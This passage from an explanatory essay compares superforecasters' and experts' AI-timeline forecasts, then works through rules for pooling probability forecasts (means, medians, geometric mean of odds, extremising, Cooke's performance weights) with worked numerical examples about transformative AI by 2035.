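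Superforecasters also lost one of their main advantages, frequent revision, because the tournament's forecasts stopped in October 2022. An expert who already followed language models closely may have lost less from this than a generalist who would have learned about them from the news after ChatGPT appeared.

Superforecasters may have been slow to notice how quickly AI was advancing, but they have changed their forecasts a lot since the tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in the tournament they gave advanced AI a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2060. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, they expected faster progress than the experts did on some questions. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

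Superforecasters also expected AI to beat their score on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting ability, sooner than the other groups did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the median forecasts in LEAP as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis suggested that AI had matched the superforecasters. That falls short of beating them, but all three medians again look too late, with the superforecasters' the closest.

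Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says that this milestone matters less than it sounds. It argues that the human score dates from 2024, that many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, and that developers can enter many systems until one scores well by luck. The questions that require the most judgement over the longest periods have yet to resolve. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but several of the panellists who had forecast an early AI win made the same points. If short, data-rich questions exaggerate an AI's forecasting skill, they may also exaggerate a superforecaster's skill at forecasting transformative AI.

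The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91).

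## Rules for combining several forecasts

Track records rarely identify a single forecast to trust. Superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress, and experts have been too optimistic about other technologies, so neither group's record justifies ignoring the other. The usual next step is pooling, which means combining several probability forecasts into one by a stated rule.

Suppose three equally credible people estimate the chance of transformative AI by 2035. An economist says 2 per cent, a superforecaster says 20 and an engineer at an AI company says 70. The common rules for combining these estimates give results from 10 to 31 per cent.

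### The arithmetic mean

The simplest rule is to average the probabilities, which statisticians call the linear pool. Here the average is (2 + 20 + 70) / 3, or 31 per cent.

The mean of the probabilities is exactly right when one of the forecasters is right and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it with an example in which one expert says 10 per cent, another says 1 per cent, and the listener can't tell whom to trust. If each expert is the reliable one in half of such cases, the event will happen in 5.5 per cent of them, which is the mean.

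*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that the Brier score of the mean forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores, because squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total. A single forecaster can still score better than the mean forecast.

The mean's weakness is that it changes little when a very low probability becomes far lower. If the economist said 0.02 per cent instead of 2, a hundredfold drop, the mean would fall only from 31 to 30 per cent.

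### The median

The median is the middle answer, here 20 per cent. It protects against people who misread the question or type an extra zero, because making an outlier more extreme doesn't change the median.

This protection also discards information. If the engineer learned something decisive and moved from 70 to 99 per cent, the median would stay at 20. In a small group, the median can also depend entirely on one person. If the superforecaster moved to 60 per cent, the median would move to 60 as well.

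The median probabilities for different periods may not sum to 100 per cent. Suppose three people each estimate the chances that AI will arrive before 2030, from 2030 to 2045, or after 2045. Each gives 80 per cent to a different period and 10 per cent to each of the others. The median is 10 per cent for every period, which leaves 70 per cent unassigned. Taking the median chance of arrival *by* each date avoids this, because those chances never fall as the date gets later.

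### The geometric mean of odds

The third rule, also known as the logarithmic pool, multiplies the odds together and takes the root:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃)^(1/3)

The three forecasts correspond to odds of 0.0204, 0.25 and 2.33. Their product is 0.0119, and its cube root is 0.228, which corresponds to a probability of 19 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

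This rule gives extreme forecasts a lot of weight. If the economist said 0.2 per cent, the pool would fall from 19 to about 10 per cent, and if she said 0.02 per cent, it would fall to 5. That is desirable if she has strong evidence but a problem if she is merely overconfident. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) adopts the convention that the pool is zero if even one person says 0 and nobody says 100 per cent.

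The geometric mean of odds is also diluted less than the arithmetic mean by forecasters who know nothing. If four forecasters say 95 per cent and a fifth, with no idea, says 50, the arithmetic mean is 86 per cent and the geometric mean of odds gives 91.

### Extremising

All three rules can be too cautious when each person holds a different part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50 per cent, and each sees a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Both now say 80 per cent, so any average of their forecasts is also 80 per cent. But someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the ratios, get odds of 16 to 1 and say 94 per cent.

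Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled probability further from 50 per cent, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power above 1. In the two-person case the right power is 2, since 4² is 16. If both people had seen the same evidence, the right power would be 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists this as a case where the plain geometric mean of odds is exact. Real groups usually fall between these two cases. For the economist, the superforecaster and the engineer, a power of 1.5 turns pooled odds of 0.228 into 0.109, a probability of 10 per cent.

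That calculation assumes that they all started from 50 per cent before considering their evidence, which nobody would do for transformative AI by 2035. If they shared a different starting point, the forecaster should extremise away from that point. She divides the pooled odds by the starting odds, raises the result to the extremising power, and multiplies by the starting odds.

| Shared starting probability | Same evidence (power 1) | Partly shared (power 1.5) | Fully separate (power 3) |
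|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 19% | 18% | 16% |
| 5% | 19% | 32% | 81% |

If the starting point is 5 per cent, extremising raises the pooled forecast of 19 per cent instead of lowering it. The pooled forecast is above the starting point, so the group's evidence favours early arrival on balance, and separate pieces of evidence should add up.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) criticises the usual practice as ad hoc because it starts with an average that probably misdescribes how people form forecasts, then adjusts it in whatever way has worked before. A follow-up, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), reports that extremising (moving the average closer to 0 or 1) generally improves averages, but that teams of superforecasters often need little or none. Their forecasts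 have already converged and are probably close to what someone with all the evidence would say.

The case for extremising forecasts of AI dates looks weak. Most forecasters read the same benchmark results and one another's posts, nobody agrees on the starting point, and no forecasts of transformative AI have resolved, so there is no data for choosing the power.

The table shows how each rule would score on the original three forecasts, with the standard version of extremising. Lower is better.

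| Rule | Pooled forecast | Brier score if AI arrives by 2035 | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three people's own scores | – | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Arithmetic mean | 31% | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 19% | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Geometric mean of odds, power 1.5 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Only the arithmetic mean beats the average person in both cases. The others have a smaller error if the event doesn't happen, but a larger one if it does.

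### Properties that no rule can combine

Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, reviewed and classified the many solutions that statisticians had already proposed. The search for a best rule had run into a mathematical obstacle. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, a more recent survey, show that no rule can have all four of these properties:

- If everyone gives an event the same probability, so does the pool.
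- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people give to that event.
- No single person always determines the result.
- Updating on new evidence and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling and then updating.

Only the arithmetic mean, with equal or unequal weights, has both of the first two properties. It has the fourth only if one person gets all the weight, which violates the third.

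The mean fails the fourth test in the running example. Suppose news arrives with a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of AI by 2035, and all three people accept that ratio. Their forecasts rise to 11, 60 and 93 per cent, with a mean of 55. But pooling first and then applying the news to the mean of 31 per cent gives 73. The geometric mean of odds gives 58 per cent in either order. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) works out which rules pass this test and when the pool must be a geometric average.

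Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that failing it is a serious fault. The engineer thought the news more likely than the economist did, so perhaps he deserves more weight once it arrives. Updating the mean gives him that extra weight. Suppose the news had a 12 per cent chance if AI was coming by 2035 and a 2 per cent chance otherwise. The engineer then gave it a 9 per cent chance overall, the superforecaster 4 per cent and the economist 2.2 per cent. Weighting their updated forecasts in those proportions gives 73 per cent, the same as updating the mean.

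The geometric rule has a different problem. When there are three or more possible outcomes, it can change a probability that everyone agrees on. Suppose two people both give a 50 per cent chance that AI arrives after 2040. One gives 45 per cent to arrival before 2030 and 5 per cent to the years between, and the other does the reverse. The geometric means are 15, 15 and 50 per cent, which sum to only 80, so the rule scales them up to 19, 19 and 62. The pooled chance of arrival after 2040 would have stayed at 50 per cent if the only options had been "before 2040" and "after 2040". A forecaster who applies this rule to dates should therefore choose the periods before seeing the answers.

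### Tests on resolved questions

Theory doesn't settle which rule is best, so researchers have also scored the rules against events. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues tested them on forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and extremising improved it further. The best extremising power was somewhere between 1.2 and 3.9, a range wide enough to offer little guidance for new questions.

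On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122 (lower is better). Without that weighting, the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily helped about twice as much as switching from the worst rule to the best. Raising the geometric mean of odds to the power of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score, to 0.115, but did worse on a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

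Tests with AI forecasters show even smaller differences between rules. In *ForecastBench* (2024), pooling three leading models gave a Brier score of 0.194 with the geometric mean of odds and 0.197 with the median, each with a margin of error of about 0.024. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) pooled ten forecasts from one system on each of 1,610 questions. The mean, the median and a mean that excluded the highest and lowest forecasts all scored about 0.114, versus 0.118 for a single forecast.

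Overall, the tests mildly favour the geometric mean of odds, and strongly favour pooling over picking one forecast at random. They are less informative about AI timelines. When every forecast lies between 10 and 90 per cent, the arithmetic and geometric rules usually differ by no more than about three points. The gap is wider when some people say 1 per cent and others say 70, as happens with transformative AI.

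### From three answers to a curve

Pooling timelines requires the further step of turning each person's answers into a curve. Grace and colleagues start from a respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 50. They then fit a gamma distribution, which begins at zero and has a long tail to the right, by minimising the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the respondent's.

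Finally, they average the curves vertically, taking the arithmetic mean, for each year, of every respondent's probability that HLMI will exist by then. In the 2023 survey, this average reached 50 per cent in 2047, which is the published date.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed that survey with different choices at each step. Curve fitting looked like the weakest step. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points, and minimising squared differences sometimes makes it match two and fit the third badly. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent, which multiplies the odds by several hundred. More than 15 per cent of the fits were extremely poor.

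Adamczewski tried a penalty that weights errors near 0 and 100 per cent more heavily, other standard families of curves, and flexible curves that pass through all three points. None of these changed the combined forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

Replacing the mean with the median mattered much more. A minority with high probabilities pulls the mean above the median in early years, and a minority with low probabilities pulls it below in later years. The median therefore rises later but more steeply, which makes the pooled forecast look more certain. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

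His other large change was to combine the HLMI answers with those about automating all occupations, because he thinks the two questions describe nearly the same event. He reports dates only for all his changes combined, and describes the size of each change's effect without giving numbers.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
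| Earlier method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski: both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His median of 2073 falls between the HLMI date of 2047 and the date for all occupations, which he calculates as 2110 and the survey paper gives as 2116. The same researchers' answers can therefore support headline dates decades apart.

There is a good argument for combining the questions, because readers were mostly seeing only the earlier result. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the later one. But the combined date of 2073 depends on giving the two questions equal weight. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so weighting by respondents would have produced an earlier date. Someone who thinks one wording is closer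 to transformative AI should use the answers to that wording instead of combining the two.

Adamczewski couldn't apply the geometric mean of odds because in nearly every year many of the curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 100 per cent. He tried capping the extreme values, but the result depended largely on the cap he chose. The arithmetic mean gave roughly the same result as the geometric mean of odds with every probability limited to between about 10 and 90 per cent. He considers that cap too severe, since the survey asked people for their 10 and 90 per cent dates.

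### Averaging years and averaging curves

It is tempting to skip the curves and average people's median years. This answers a different question, as a hypothetical pair of forecasters shows.

| Chance of AI by | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 5% | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| Average | 27.5% | 50% | 57.5% | 75% |

The two forecasters' medians are 2030 and 2070, which average to 2050, but the average of their probability curves reaches 50 per cent in 2035. The first forecaster is confident and puts nearly all his probability on arrival by then, so the second needs to add only a little. The average of the medians also leaves out the 27.5 per cent chance of arrival by 2030, which may matter most to someone who has to prepare.

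Averaging years fails when someone answers "never". Grace and colleagues recorded such answers as 100 million years. When respondents gave the number of years until a 50 per cent chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 70 and the mean was 784,000. Fewer than one "never" in a hundred can produce a mean that large. A vertical average, which averages the probabilities for each year, avoids this problem because a person who says "never" contributes a probability of about zero in every year. The published results barely depend on which very large number represents "never".

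Dropping respondents who say transformative AI will never arrive would bias the result toward early dates. If 45 of 100 people expect it by 2045, 35 expect it later and 20 say never, dropping the 20 raises the share expecting it by 2045 from 45 to 56 per cent.

Many people think there is some chance that transformative AI will never arrive. Someone who puts that chance at 20 per cent has a cumulative curve that levels off at 80 per cent, which a gamma curve can't match because it always climbs to 100. It is better to ask separately for the chance that AI ever arrives, as LEAP does with its question about AGI before 2100. Each person's conditional forecast should be multiplied by that chance before pooling, because the order changes the result. Suppose one person gives a 90 per cent chance that AI ever arrives and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance that it comes by 2040. Another gives 40 and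 20 per cent. Their overall chances for 2040 are 72 and 8 per cent, which average 40 per cent. Averaging each part across the two people first and then multiplying gives 32.5 per cent.

### Discussion as an alternative to formulas

Unlike a formula, discussion can reveal that the economist has never heard of a result that the engineer takes for granted. In a Delphi study, participants forecast anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then forecast again, usually for two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to change an answer and harder for the most senior person to dominate.

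If an economist in the group moves from 2 to 15 per cent because she has learned a fact, the group's forecast improves in a way that averaging the first answers could not match. *AIA Forecaster* offers some indirect evidence for this from AI systems. Adding a supervisor that investigated disagreements between the individual forecasts worked substantially better than averaging them.

But people may also change their forecasts during discussion just to match the group. The forecasts then agree more closely without reflecting any more evidence, and an outsider could mistake the agreement for several people reaching the same view independently. Organisers should therefore record forecasts before and after the discussion, and the reason for each large change. They should also extremise the combined forecast less, if at all, because participants who have shared their evidence no longer hold separate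 pieces of it.

Discussion can also leave a disagreement almost unchanged, as it did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

With a spread that wide, the choice of formula largely determines the pooled forecast. The arithmetic mean of those two percentiles is 18.5 per cent, more than 200 times the 0.07 per cent given by the geometric mean of odds. Adding one of the seven zeros would reduce the geometric result to zero. If discussion has not narrowed such a gap, a forecaster should report the pooled results from at least two rules.

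### Different milestones and real disagreement

Rules for combining forecasts make sense only when the forecasts describe the same event. Suppose the engineer's 70 per cent was really for an automated coder by 2035. To convert it into a forecast of transformative AI, a forecaster might guess that transformative AI has a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 if automated coders do, and a 2 per cent chance if they don't. The engineer's forecast then implies 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 29 per cent. Replacing 70 with 29 lowers the arithmetic mean of the three forecasts from 31 to 17 per cent, a bigger change than switching to the geometric mean of odds would have made. The two conditional probabilities are guesses, but using the original 70 per cent amounts to guessing that the two milestones always arrive together.

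Some disagreement will remain after translation, and the pooled number does not show it. Forecasts of 20, 20 and 20 per cent have the same median as 2, 20 and 70. In Adamczewski's analysis, the median chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 was 20 per cent, but the middle half of answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10 per cent said "a lot".

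Elkin and Pettigrew discuss rules that give a range instead of a single probability, one of which satisfies every property on their list. In the running example, the simplest range would be 2 to 70 per cent. This range doesn't misrepresent any expert's view, but it doesn't settle whether a government should spend money now on a precaution that is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 15 per cent.

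Sarma and colleagues suggest finding out whether experts differ over facts, theories or values, and choosing in advance which observations should trigger a change of plan. The economist and the engineer might agree that if AI agents complete month-long projects without supervision by 2028, that would be strong evidence for the engineer's view. In that case the pooled forecast will probably change a lot within two years, and a government might prefer precautions that it can expand or cancel quickly. If the two experts expect to see the same things until 2034, the government will learn very little by waiting.

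## Setting the weights, with a forecast worked through

Any pooling formula needs a weight for each forecast, and weighting every forecast equally is still a choice. If a forecaster collects one survey median, one superforecaster median and forecasts from twenty engineers at the same company, equal weights give the engineers more than 90 per cent of the total. Whether that much weight is justified depends on how accurate the engineers are and how often they make the same mistakes as one another.

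### What twenty colleagues are worth

Suppose *n* equally accurate people estimate the same quantity. If their errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels in the average. The average then has 1/*n* of one person's error variance (the typical squared error). If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the part that everyone shares doesn't cancel, and the average has (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of one person's variance. The group is therefore worth

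*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Twenty colleagues with *r* = 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or 1.9.

| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 20 people | 200 people | Any number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 200 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
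| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With *r* = 0.5, a twenty-first colleague adds the equivalent of only 0.004 of an independent person. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the colleagues' adds one full independent person, but only if the forecaster gives the outsider about a third of the total weight instead of an equal share of 1/21.

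Published correlations between experts' forecasts are often very high. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites 0.60 for staff at *Time* magazine forecasting its page sales and up to 0.97 for sports forecasters. But two good forecasters will agree partly because both are close to the truth, so the formula uses the correlation between their errors instead.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke 2025) estimated something closer to this from 40 panels with 698 experts, using questions whose answers were known. Cooke recorded where the true answer fell in each expert's probability distribution and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. At that level, twenty people provide about as much information as 2.4 independent experts. Agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed, so a forecaster shouldn't give the engineers extra weight for being unanimous.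 Their correlation may well be higher than 0.39, because they all work at one company and nobody has received feedback on a forecast of transformative AI.

### Common reading and herding

Broomell and Budescu model an expert's opinion as a weighted average of several cues plus some random error. In their model, the correlation between experts' opinions depends heavily on the correlation between the cues. If two experts each rely on a single, different cue and make no random errors, their opinions are exactly as correlated as the two cues. For example, one engineer might watch internal benchmark scores while another watches how often she accepts the AI's code unchanged. Both cues depend on the same AI, so if it is unusually good at tidy tasks, both engineers will overestimate progress even if they have never discussed it.

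Experts also tend to have similar training, read the same reports and discuss their views with each other, even outside the companies. For example, a superforecaster and an academic may both base their forecasts on METR's chart of time horizons, and an error in the chart would then affect both.

Herding is the tendency to move one's forecast towards other people's, either because they may know more or because standing alone is uncomfortable. Suppose twenty people each form an independent estimate, then average it with the same famous forecast, which is as accurate as their own. Half of the error variance in each result now comes from the famous forecast, so *r* rises from 0 to 0.5. Someone who sees the twenty results may think that many people have confirmed the famous forecast, when much of the agreement comes from everyone having included it in their average.

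A forecaster can't measure *r* for predictions of transformative AI, but she can ask the engineers what their forecasts are based on. If fifteen of the twenty mention the same internal chart, *r* is probably high. A low correlation isn't always a good sign, since careless people also make unrelated errors.

### Cooke's classical model

The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they do on a test, usually of ten or more seed questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will.

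For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, and the truth should fall in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With ten questions, such an expert would miss their 90 per cent range three or more times in about 7 per cent of tests, but seven or more times in only one test in 110,000. The score therefore drops steeply as misses accumulate.

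The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a broad background range. Halving the width of the 90 per cent range roughly doubles the score. The analyst multiplies the calibration and information scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff. An invented panel shows the effect.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
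|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ranges that usually contain the answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Narrower ranges, some misses | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | 17% |
| Very narrow ranges, mostly misses | 0.00001 | 3 | 0.00003 | 0% |

Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores usually differ by a factor of only a few, so experts can't make up for frequent misses by sounding precise. An engineer who is sure of every date would see his forecasts lose nearly all their weight after a handful of misses.

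### The evidence on performance weights

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts were so poorly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject their probabilities. When the team set the weights using 80 per cent of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

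They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck, by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. Most of the real panels had larger differences than shuffling produced. They estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

Cooke invented the method, and much of the evidence in its favour comes from him and his collaborators. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether it rewards honest answers and whether it still does well on questions not used to set the weights. In 14 studies, he removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Other researchers later ran the same test on 40 studies and found no significant difference.

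Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that this test is biased. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80 per cent chance on every toss of a coin, another gives it 20 per cent, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, which makes their pooled forecast 50 per cent. If the test holds back one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second on the remaining tosses, so the pool gives the held-back tail only a 32 per cent chance. When Colson and Cooke held back larger groups of questions instead, performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies.

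The reply is convincing about the bias, but equal weights were still better calibrated on new questions, with an average calibration score of 0.54 across the 49 studies, compared with 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights scored better overall because they gave much narrower ranges. A government that mainly wants to avoid being surprised by transformative AI might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

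The weights can also be very unstable. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the analysts recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of them had weights that ranged from zero to 100% across the sets.

Pooling the experts' distributions with equal weights may provide most of the benefit of performance weighting, and it requires no seed questions. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from taking the median of their performance-weighted distributions, and 1.46 times as large as those from equal-weight pooling.

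### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have had similar trouble improving on equal weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that the simple average often outperforms more sophisticated weighting schemes. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle because weights that account for accuracy ought to do better.

The leading explanation is that people have to estimate the weights, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the ideal weights would improve it. For example, suppose two forecasters make independent errors, with a variance of 1 for the better forecaster and 1.5 for the other. The ideal weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, only about 4 per cent higher.

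Someone who doesn't know the true variances has to estimate them from past errors. After ten questions, her estimate of the better forecaster's weight will typically be off by about 0.15, and the combined variance will average about 0.66, which is worse than she would get with equal weights. Estimated weights start to beat equal weights only after about 23 independent questions, and then only slightly.

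*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes a more general result by Smith and Wallis, who showed that estimated weights are often further from the ideal than equal weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that two sets of weights must be "surprisingly disparate" before the difference between their forecasts means much.

Equal weights do badly when one forecaster is much worse than the other. If the variances are 1 and 10, equal weights give a combined variance of 2.75, while ideal weights give 0.91. Even rough estimates of the variances should capture most of that gain. This may explain why Cooke's results differ from the economists'. His panels included very poorly calibrated people, whereas economists often combine statistical models of similar quality.

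Forecasters of AI have short records, and their errors on different benchmarks tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmark questions count as fewer than two independent ones by the same formula. The scores so far might justify giving no weight to someone who has been wildly wrong many times, but we can't use them to decide whether superforecasters deserve a weight of 0.25 or 0.35.

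### Seed questions for AI

A good set of seed questions would cover several stages between a better model and a changed economy, and leave out questions whose answers some participants already know. For example, an Anthropic employee who has seen the company's accounts shouldn't earn weight by forecasting its revenue.

| Possible seed question | What it would test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a new benchmark in a year's time | Speed of progress in AI's abilities | Errors on different benchmarks go together |
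| Speedup in the next randomised trial of coding tools | Whether those abilities save time | Keen users may refuse to take part |
| Share of large firms using AI agents for a named task | Speed of adoption | Changes slowly, so "no change" may score well |
| Power use of the largest AI data centre in a year's time | Growth in computing power | Some insiders know the building plans |
| Number of unsupervised robots in commercial warehouses | Progress in the physical world | Hard to count |

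Some older forecasts could help test whole groups. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 published researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The superforecasters' forecasts about growth in training compute, made in the 2022 tournament, have also already proved wrong. However, anyone choosing seed questions after the fact can pick ones that make a particular group look bad, so it is better to choose them in advance.

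Large AI surveys are poorly suited to the classical model. Cooke and colleagues prefer interviews or supervised meetings to mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply. Seed questions would also lengthen surveys that are already long. LEAP is a better candidate because the same people answer new questions every month. Once enough of those questions have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute could compare its panel's equally weighted AGI date with a performance-weighted one. If the two dates were close, the argument over weights would matter much less, although neither date would show that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to forecasting transformative AI.

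### A forecast from start to finish

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability of transformative AI by the end of 2035. A broad survey of researchers implies 10 per cent, a group of superforecasters says 15, and twenty engineers at one AI company each say 60. She has checked that they all mean the same event. She has no seed questions, so she has to set the weights by judgement.

She pools with the geometric mean of odds, by averaging the log-odds (the natural logarithms of the odds).

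| Source | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 0.18 | −1.73 |
| Each of twenty insiders | 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |

If she gives each of the 22 lines in her notes equal weight, the average log-odds are (−2.20 − 1.73 + 20 × 0.41)/22, or 0.19, which is a probability of 55 per cent. The survey of many hundreds of people then counts for no more than one engineer. If she had happened to meet only two engineers, the same method would have given 31 per cent.

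She therefore treats the insiders as one group. If errors within every group have a correlation of about 0.5, each group provides about as much information as two independent people, whatever its size, so equal weights of a third would be natural. She raises the insiders' weight to 0.4 because they have used models that the others haven't seen, and gives the other two groups 0.3 each. She doesn't raise the insiders' weight further because they all work at the same company and own shares in it.

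The pooled log-odds are 0.3 × (−2.20) + 0.3 × (−1.73) + 0.4 × 0.41, or −1.02, which corresponds to odds of 0.36 and a probability of 27 per cent.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Then she reads a striking post by another employee of the same company, who describes what a new internal model can do. She was always likely to hear from the loudest of 200 employees, so she settles on a likelihood ratio of only 1.55. Multiplying her odds of 0.36 by 1.55 gives odds of 0.56, which raises her forecast to 36 per cent.

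This is correct if the observation is new to everyone whose forecast she has pooled. But the twenty engineers have probably used the same model, in which case their 60 per cent already reflects the observation. Without it, their odds would have been 1.5/1.55, or 0.97, which is a probability of 49 per cent, and the pooled forecast would have been 23 per cent instead of 27. The observation had therefore raised her forecast by four points before she read the post, and applying the full ratio counts the insiders' share of it twice.

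Ignoring the post altogether may also be wrong, because the survey respondents and the superforecasters may not have known about the model. If they didn't, she can apply the ratio to those two groups only, which raises the survey from 10 to 15 per cent and the superforecasters from 15 to 21. Pooling these with the insiders' unchanged 60 gives 32 per cent.

Even 32 per cent may be slightly too high. She gave the insiders extra weight because they had seen things the other groups hadn't, but she is now treating the other groups as if they knew one of those things. Weighting all three groups equally would give 29 per cent. Reasonable answers range from 27 per cent, if everybody already knew about it, to 36 per cent, if nobody did.

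She can narrow the range by comparing dates. If the engineers gave their forecasts in June and the company finished the model in September, they can't have taken the model into account, although they may have expected something like it. She could also ask a few of them what they would have said before they used the model. It would be worse still if one of the twenty had written the post, because she might then count one person's testimony twice, as a forecast and as separate evidence.

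### Which choice matters most

The table repeats the calculation with other weights. The last column uses the full ratio of 1.55, as if the post were new to everyone.

| Survey | Superforecasters | Insiders | Pooled forecast | After the post, if new to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/22 | 1/22 | 20/22 | 55% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 37% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 27% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 27% | 37% |
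| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 26% | 35% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 24% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 18% | 26% |

Whether the insiders count as twenty voices or as one group matters most, moving the forecast by 28 points. After that, each extra 0.1 of weight for the insiders adds about five points. The split between the survey and the superforecasters hardly matters, because the two nearly agree. Evidence that superforecasters have been too slow on AI should therefore change this forecast very little, unless she moves weight from them to the insiders.

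Mistaking which milestone a forecast refers to can matter as much as the choice of weights. If the insiders' 60 per cent was for an automated coder, and they would give transformative AI only 25 per cent, the pooled forecast falls from 27 to 17 per cent, about as much as it would if their weight were halved.

### Deferring to others or reporting one's own view

Suppose the forecaster had studied the trends and reached her own estimate of 45 per cent before she saw anyone else's numbers. She now has to decide how far to move towards the pooled 27 per cent, and which number to tell other people.

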